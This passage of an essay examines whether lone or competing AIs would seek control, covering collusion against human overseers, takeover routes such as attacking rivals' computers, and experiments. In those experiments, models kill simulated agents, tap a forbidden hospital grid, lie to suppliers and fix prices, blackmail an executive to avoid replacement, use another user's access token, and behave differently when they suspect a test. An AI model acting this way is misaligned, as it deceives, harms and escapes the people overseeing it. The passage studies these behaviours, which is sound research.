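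Suppose one AI puts everything it earns into growth and doubles in size every year. Another uses a little of what it earns to help people and grows by 95 per cent a year. If they start out equal, the kinder AI has 22 per cent of their combined resources after 50 years and 7 per cent after 100. But it has grown enormously, so it can do far more for people than it could at the start. Its smaller share becomes a serious problem if the larger AI can take its resources or if the two compete for the same limited supply. If defence is easy, the kinder AI may keep what it has.

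Carlsmith says that before accepting Alexander's conclusion, we would need to know how much of a disadvantage each kind of goodness is. An honest AI, for example, might attract more customers and allies. We would also need to know how well AIs more intelligent than people would cooperate, and where our actual economy would go if nobody restrained it.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies more hopefully that cooperation can survive if people are only 95 per cent selfish. That much goodwill would not be enough in the lake. When a farmer removes the filter, he gains 14 and the other nine lose 54 in total. If he counts their losses at 5 per cent, they weigh only 2.7 against his gain, so he would still remove it. But a small amount of goodwill might be enough to get the farmers to agree on an inspector. If the inspector fined anyone without a filter 15, nobody would gain by removing one.

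Alexander himself wanted a much more drastic remedy, "a Gardener over the entire universe" who would protect human values from competition. He recognised that central control risks producing another Stalin, and Carlsmith concludes that he was willing to take a substantial part of that risk. An AI that cared about people and accepted Alexander's argument could therefore have a benevolent reason to defeat its rivals and become a singleton. The inspector in the lake needs much less power than this Gardener, but must still be strong enough to collect the fine from the largest farm.

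### Collusion against people

AIs that could agree on an inspector might also agree to work against people. AI guardians and informers would then be useless, because they would not stop or expose the other AIs. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could prevent such collusion, and he updated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

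Drexler thinks AIs can collude most easily when they are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and can see what the others do. Collusion is also easier if a plot can succeed without all of them cooperating. He would reverse these conditions. Several different AIs would propose plans, and others would be trained to find faults in them. People would choose among the plans, and specialised AIs would carry out the chosen ones in small steps. The AIs would have few ways to communicate, and each would know only what its task required.

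Drexler's emphasis on numbers and variety makes sense. If each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a plot, a plot by three AIs has a 73 per cent chance of staying secret, and a plot by twenty has a 12 per cent chance. But twenty copies of one model might all make the same decision. The plot would then have a 90 per cent chance of staying secret, as if there were only one AI.

One objection is that very capable AIs would find a way to cooperate if they could all gain from it. They might even predict each other's choices well enough to coordinate without communicating. Drexler's answer is to design the arrangement so that a self-interested AI would expect to lose by colluding. This seems feasible for systems that answer one question at a time and remember nothing afterwards. It would be much harder with AIs that run companies, talk to each other all day and work together for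 years, because they have many of the features that Drexler says make collusion easier.

Those features also help AIs form a coalition against an aggressor, because they need to communicate, observe what the others do and trust each other to join the fight. Preventing AIs from conspiring may therefore make it harder for them to unite against a dangerous AI.

Keeping AIs separate may also be difficult. Brin (2026) expects AIs to understand splitting into independent units, since they can do it whenever they like, but he is less sure that they would stay separate enough to compete sincerely. Two copies of one AI could convincingly fake a rivalry in front of humans while sharing the same goals.

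### Can one AI pull away?

All these forms of restraint depend on the AIs remaining roughly equal. Millidge argues that a self-improving AI can pull far ahead of the rest only if its capability doubles in much less time than its closest competitor needs to catch up. If the competitor reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, the leader's capability would have to double in much less than six months.

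| Time for capability to double | Doublings in six months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 times |
| 1 month | 6 | 64 times |
| 1 week | 26 | About 67 million times |

Millidge points out that developers now commonly take three to six months to train a new model, so a six-month lead allows only one or two rounds of improvement. Older accounts of runaway AI imagined its capabilities doubling within hours or even seconds. An AI might improve faster than Millidge's timeline by learning as it works or by improving the software around its model, but he doesn't know how much it would gain that way.

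The leader's advantage also depends on whether progress speeds up or slows down. If both AIs keep doubling in capability every three months, the leader stays four times as capable. If the doublings get faster, the leader pulls further ahead. With diminishing returns, the competitor catches up. For example, if capability grew with the square of the time spent improving, an AI that had been improving for 12 months would be four times as capable as one that had spent 6. Four years later, it would be only about 1.2 times as capable. Millidge leans towards diminishing returns, partly because developers have to keep multiplying the resources they use in training to get steady gains, but he calls the evidence circumstantial.

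A leader would still have to turn its capability into control before the others caught up. Millidge thinks the quickest way might be to break into competitors' computers and delete or quietly damage their AIs. A biological weapon might take weeks or months to prepare, and winning elections would take years. A fourfold advantage could therefore be enough if computer networks are easy to attack, but even a much larger one might not be enough if they are well defended.

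Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, adds that competitors only need to stop the leader from taking over the world, which usually takes less time than taking it over themselves. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the United States did not test an atomic bomb until July 1945. That delay is a good reason to doubt that a scientific breakthrough would immediately make one AI supreme. But an attack on competitors' computers could leave them far less time to respond than the Soviet Union had.

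An AI might also pull ahead of its rivals slowly, without a breakthrough. Large human organisations lose efficiency because their members pursue their own interests and pass on information slowly. Millidge and Wu expect AIs to have much less of this trouble, so a large AI might keep growing where a human empire would stall. Tivy instead expects a very large AI to split into warring factions. If Tivy is wrong, other AIs would have to keep combining against the leader for a very long time to restrain it.

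### Whom a peace among AIs protects

AIs could reach a stable peace with each other that leaves people out. Millidge suggests that AIs might end a stalemate by dividing the universe according to how much power each has on Earth. If the AIs held all the power, they would have no reason to give people a share unless at least one of them cared about people. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European governments similarly agreed on rules for claiming African territory without any African representatives present.

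In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026), Inoue applies Aristotle's classification of governments by how many people rule and for whose benefit. Inoue classes a world of competing AIs as an oligarchy, in which a few rule for their own benefit, and thinks it very unlikely that they would cooperate for the good of all. But this conclusion follows partly from Inoue's definition of such a world as one where the powerful generally ignore outsiders. Inoue is more hopeful about an "ecosystem" in which people, companies and AIs depend on each other. AIs would then have a reason to keep people safe, at least while they needed them.

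Rivalry could protect people even if no AI cared about them. If one AI seized people's land and factories, it would become stronger, so the others might defend people to prevent that. This protection would end if the AIs agreed to divide the land and factories equally, because none would then gain on the others. Thompson argues that people could flee from one AI to another, but this too could fail, because it requires an AI that wants to take them in and others that let them go.

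Other AIs could also help people and an AI trust each other. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that, under present law, the two sides are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by disempowering the other although both would be better off at peace. For example, each side might get 3 points if neither attacks and 1 if both do, while a side that attacks alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If other AIs could be relied on to take 2 points from any attacker, each side would always do better by not attacking.

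To reduce the danger of conflict, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights. If AIs relied on the same courts as people to protect their property, they would have more reason to keep those courts working. But AIs might set up their own courts, and a law that protected one AI from another would not have to protect anyone else.

Wu concludes that people would probably be safer with several competing AIs than with one. But in the worst case Wu describes, the AIs rule together, enslave people while they are useful and later let them die out.

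| | Lone AI | Plural setting |
|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | The AI's own goals, and its fear of people or of a future AI | Wars between AIs, careless races, pressure to give up good values, and deals at people's expense |
| Source of restraint | The AI's own values, and people while they can still stop it | Other AIs, if they are about as strong, can defend themselves and don't collude |
| Chance of correcting a mistake | Low once nobody can overrule the AI, unless it wants correction | Higher if other AIs can contain a faulty one; low if a single faulty AI can cause a catastrophe or all share the same fault |

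## What experiments with current AI systems show

A direct test of whether having no rivals makes an AI peaceable would run the same model with and without competitors, with plentiful and scarce resources, and with and without a threat of shutdown. Researchers could count how often the model tried to take control from others in each of the eight combinations. If competition is what makes agents aggressive, a model on its own should almost never try. If control helps with nearly any goal, the model should keep trying even without competitors, and perhaps try more often once nobody could stop it.

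Each experiment so far covers only a few of these combinations, and none gives a model the power a lone AI would have. Harris's dominant gridworld AI was far ahead of its simulated human but operated on a tiny grid, and the models that played kings and managers controlled only a pot of money. Even the strongest current systems have clear limits. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The experiments can show how models use small opportunities, but the systems tested are far from able to take over the world.

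### Hungry agents

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models into a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Each agent uses energy every turn, gains 50 units when it reaches food, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but gave the agents no goal, not even to stay alive.

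In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They then repeated the test with one sentence added to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (without the game sentence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
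| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Three of the eight models killed to get energy, which supports the view that desperate circumstances can make an AI aggressive. But the other five never attacked in the same circumstances. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their results don't support this, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, never attacked.

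The game sentence makes the attacks hard to interpret. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o attacked less in a game because its aggression had come from a real survival instinct, which a game did not trigger. GPT-4o may instead have been playing the role of a starving creature, and the extra sentence may have given it a different role. The numbers are also very small. They fit six trials of each kind, which would mean GPT-4o attacked five times without the sentence and once with it. If the sentence had no effect, a gap that large would still appear about one time in twelve.

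A test without any other agent is another reason to doubt that these models had a consistent wish to survive. Masumori and Ikegami told an agent to fetch treasure and put a deadly poison zone in its way. GPT-4o, which had always completed the task when the path was safe, now did so only a third of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro walked into the poison every time, although it had killed another agent in half of the starvation trials. If it had killed because it valued its own survival, it should have hesitated to enter the poison. More likely, the model did what each set of instructions seemed to call for. The agents that refused to cross protected themselves without harming anyone, so even a real wish to survive does not have to lead to aggression.

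Masumori and Ikegami also watched larger groups in a world with plenty of food and a limit of 60 agents. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled on the food patches once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce. GPT-4o agents kept exploring and occasionally attacked each other, though they also shared a lot. The GPT-4.1-mini agents behaved like an AI whose wants are easily met, but plentiful food can't explain why they were peaceful, because GPT-4.1-mini didn't attack when it was starving either.

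### Stealing in times of plenty

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) varied scarcity more systematically. Four copies of one model each needed about 12.5 units of power to survive for 13 turns. They could draw on a small shared battery, give each other power, or tap a city grid for 10 units at a time. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the grid supplied hospitals and homes, and that tapping it was forbidden and "directly harms humans".

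Under scarcity, each agent started with 10 units and the battery held another 10, so all four could survive if each drew 2.5. They started with 15 each under moderate supply and 30 each under abundance, so they could survive without drawing anything. The table shows how many times the four agents together tapped the grid, averaged over ten runs, for eight of the eleven models.

| Model | Scarcity | Moderate supply | Abundance |
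|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.4 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) | 21.0 | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 31.3 | 27.6 | 19.7 |
| o4-mini | 34.2 | 30.8 | 26.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.0 | 34.3 | 24.7 |

The worst-behaved models behaved worse when resources were scarce, but scarcity explains only part of what they did. When resources were abundant, the four Gemini 2.0 Flash agents started with a total of 120 units and needed only 50, yet they took almost 250 more from the hospitals and homes. This counts against the hope that an AI will leave people alone once it has enough.

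Some of the stealing may have come from caution or poor arithmetic rather than greed. One Gemini agent wrote, "My power is at 16, which is dangerously low," when it had at most nine turns left to survive. The instructions also encouraged this by making survival the agent's primary goal, to be achieved by "maintaining your personal power", and by urging it to act decisively. A model could read that as an order to keep its power as high as possible.

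Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely drew on the grid, even though on average more than half of its agents died under scarcity. This is the best evidence in the study that a model's own values can keep it from breaking a rule even when breaking it would save the model. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because all the agents could have survived by sharing the battery evenly, and they may not have foreseen their deaths.

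Mohammadi and Yavari also told the agents that they would feel guilty after tapping the grid. Under scarcity, this cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's total from 36 to 8.5 and Qwen's from 31.3 to 20.8. If a couple of sentences can change a model's conduct this much, the original figures reflect the instructions as much as the model.

Nobody ran these agents alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of having other agents present. The copies could have saved each other by handing over power, but most models never did. Other simulated societies have turned out better. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Dai and colleagues. Its agents began as rivals, each gaining only at another's expense, and gradually learned to cooperate under a social contract.

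Developers have released several much stronger generations of models since those tested in both survival experiments, so the rates in the tables describe systems that few people still use. The size of the differences between models in identical circumstances is the result most likely to remain valid.

### Training models to win customers

Competition can also affect a model before deployment, by determining which behaviour its developers reward. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people said which they preferred, and El and Zou trained the model on the winner.

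The trained models became more persuasive and, in nine cases out of ten, less honest or more harmful, despite instructions to stick to the truth. The biggest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. The share of its sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9 to at most 1.4 per cent. The share of Llama's posts containing disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent under one of the training methods.

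This result is a small example of the selection that worries Hendrycks. Nobody wanted the models to lie, but lying sometimes helped them win, so they learned to lie more. It supports the view that a race could teach an AI bad behavior that it might keep after winning.

It's less clear that competition was the cause. Both versions of each message came from the same model, and the training rewarded whichever one pleased the audience. A company with no competitors could train its model in almost the same way to sell more. To isolate the effect of rivalry, El and Zou would have needed a comparison group of models trained to persuade an audience that had nobody else to choose. The behaviour they measured was also far from domination, since a seller that exaggerates still depends on people choosing to buy.

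### Vending machines, alone and side by side

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, provides the closest thing to a direct comparison of models with and without rivals. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates prices by email and deals with customers, and its score is the money in its account at the end. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

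Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for the three models in both the solo and Arena versions. Each model started with $500 and ran alone six times, and then all three played together in four Arena games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance with competitors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
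| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

All three models made less money when they had competitors, which gives a model a financial reason to get rid of its competitors or make a deal with them. None of the three made such a deal. Opus 5.5 considered fixing prices with the others about thirty times and rejected the idea every time.

But all three lied to suppliers, and Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 did so even when running alone. In one solo run, after its supplier refused a discount, Opus 5.5 told a competing supplier that it was already paying the discounted prices it had asked for, and the new supplier matched them. In another run, it reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and presented the results as its old distributor's prices. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up.

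These solo lies are evidence against the idea that an AI misbehaves only because it has rivals. No other AI was selling drinks, and the model lied to get lower prices from suppliers so that it could make more money. The lies are poor evidence of a move toward domination, though, because people often bluff about competing offers without wanting to rule anyone. Individual examples also can't show whether competition makes lying more frequent. To find out, someone would have to compare how many lies the model tells per hundred emails to suppliers when it runs alone and when it runs in the Arena.

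Reliably distinguishing a misconduct rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent takes about 200 runs in each condition. Each run simulates a year and costs $476 in fees with Opus 5.5, so testing that one model in all eight combinations of company, scarcity and threat would cost about $760,000.

### Cartels

Some kinds of misconduct require other agents. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. Its successors have varied in whether they collude.

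In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 no longer lied to suppliers or tried to control its competitors' supplies, but it still joined cartels. In one game it agreed to fix prices and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. It also threatened a competitor that was undercutting the agreement, saying that it and its partner had deeper reserves and that "Eastport would bleed out first". The two partners avoided competing with each other at their customers' expense, and used their combined strength against a weaker AI.

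*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 wrote to other agents about six times as often as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, but a larger share of its messages were also attempts to coordinate. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later considered proposing it as "market stabilization".

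Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces across all runs, while a GPT model broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one. If powerful AIs behaved like this, they would have trouble sustaining a conspiracy against people or a coalition against an aggressor.

Then Opus 5.5 refused to collude. The Arena was no less competitive than before, although the opponents were different. The change from one version to the next suggests that what a model learned in training matters at least as much as whether it has competitors. The most honest model, GPT-6 Astra, never lied, according to Andon Labs, and had the highest solo score, $15,515. So a developer would not have to choose a dishonest model to win, at least in this simulated market.

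Of these models, Fable 5 came closest to seeking domination. It planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Control was a means of making money, which Fable 5 had been told to do. An AI without rivals would have no competitor to lock in, but it could try the same thing with people, who also need suppliers.

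### Models that suspect a test

Many of these models realised that they were in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later Vending-Bench test, describes an extreme case. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout its simulated year that it was in a test, and it remembered details from the paper that described the benchmark. It assumed that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It was partly right, because Andon Labs deliberately includes dishonest suppliers and awkward customers. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth.

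A model's suspicions about its situation can make it behave better or worse. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only "part of the simulation anyway". A model that reasons this way may behave better with real people than in a test. Opus 4.8 considered whether someone would report it for collusion, and sometimes declined to collude because it expected a penalty. Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that usually gave ethical reasons for staying honest.

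A model that holds back to avoid a penalty may stop holding back when no one can impose one, just as Thompson's zinc buyer paid only while people could punish theft. This makes Opus 4.8's better record less reassuring. However, a model's written reasoning is only a partial guide to what produced its choice.

More realistic tests help only up to a point. Researchers can hide the signs that a vending business is simulated, but it would be very hard to persuade a capable model that it had really become the most powerful agent on Earth.

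### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) directly varied the threats that models faced. In the experiments, 16 models from several developers handled email at an invented company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to have it replaced and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

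Anthropic then varied the model's reasons for acting. In some versions, the model was to be replaced by one with the same goals, so the replacement threatened only the model itself. In others, nobody threatened the model, but the company had adopted a plan that conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. In each of these versions, some models behaved harmfully, for example by blackmailing the executive or leaking documents to a competitor. When there was neither a threat nor a conflict, the models almost never misbehaved.

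A threat was enough to provoke blackmail, as people who expect a secure AI to be peaceable can point out. But a conflict over goals was also enough, without any threat. Security would remove only the first cause, since a lone AI that nobody could switch off might still disagree with people about what to do. Only the versions without a threat come close to the situation of an AI without rivals, because the successor in the other versions counts as a rival.

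All of this happened in scenarios designed to leave the model few other ways to achieve its goal. The affair was also an obvious cue for blackmail, which usually follows in the kind of thrillers models are trained on. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in about 7 per cent of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. Fable 5's remark about simulated customers would suggest the opposite pattern. The gap may mean that models take threats more seriously when they believe them, or that the runs in which the model noticed the test differed in other ways.

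### Overstepping with nobody to beat

Models also exceed their permissions when they face no threat or competitor but can't otherwise finish a task. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, a news article about that model's release, gives an example from Anthropic's testing. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 to submit a change to a software project but didn't give it the necessary login. The model found another user's access token and used it instead of asking for a login.

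In October 2026, Anthropic reported similar behaviour outside invented scenarios. During evaluations and ordinary internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to American government agencies. Usually it had worked around a restriction when it should have given up. Anthropic judged the harm minimal, but it stopped giving models live internet access in its internal evaluations.

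These incidents avoid some of the simulations' weaknesses, because the websites were real and nobody had written a story in which the model was about to die or lose to a competitor. They show that a model can override limits people have set even when it has no rival. But they are a collection of cases rather than an experiment, so we can't tell from them how often the same model would have stopped, or whether a competitor would have made it try harder to get past the limits.

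After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. The launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

This result supports LeCun's view that engineers can correct such behaviour. Neither the model nor its successor had rivals, yet the first overstepped about half the time and the second never did, so being alone neither caused the problem nor cured it. But OpenAI designed the test around a particular incident, and a model may learn to respect the boundaries of a computer system without learning to respect every other limit people might want to set.

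### Persistence or a wish for control?

The website incidents look like persistence. Claude met an obstacle to its task and went around it, as Russell's coffee robot might go around a locked door. This explanation doesn't require Claude to have enjoyed having access to government sites or wanted to keep it.

Researchers could check this by seeing what a model does once the task is over. A model that was merely persistent should make no effort to keep a borrowed access token after the change had gone through or someone had told it that the change was no longer needed. A model that valued control for its own sake would keep the token, look for more, or resist giving it back. An intermediate case is a model that keeps the token because it expects more tasks for which the access might be useful. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour, and finding it would be the most informative result.

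Most of the misconduct in these experiments served a goal someone had set. Opus 5.5 invented prices to make money, and Fable 5 aimed to control a competitor's supplies for the same reason. The Gemini agents that drained the city grid when resources were plentiful came closest to gathering resources they didn't need, but they were following instructions to maintain their power. None of this behavior requires a wish to dominate, as Zador and LeCun would expect of systems that did not evolve.

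Even so, persistence can be dangerous, especially in a long task. Submitting a change to a software project takes minutes, and one borrowed access token is enough to do it. Running a vending machine takes a simulated year, which is long enough for a model to find a use for controlling someone else's supplies. The AI that runs the power grid would have ten years to find similar uses for control.
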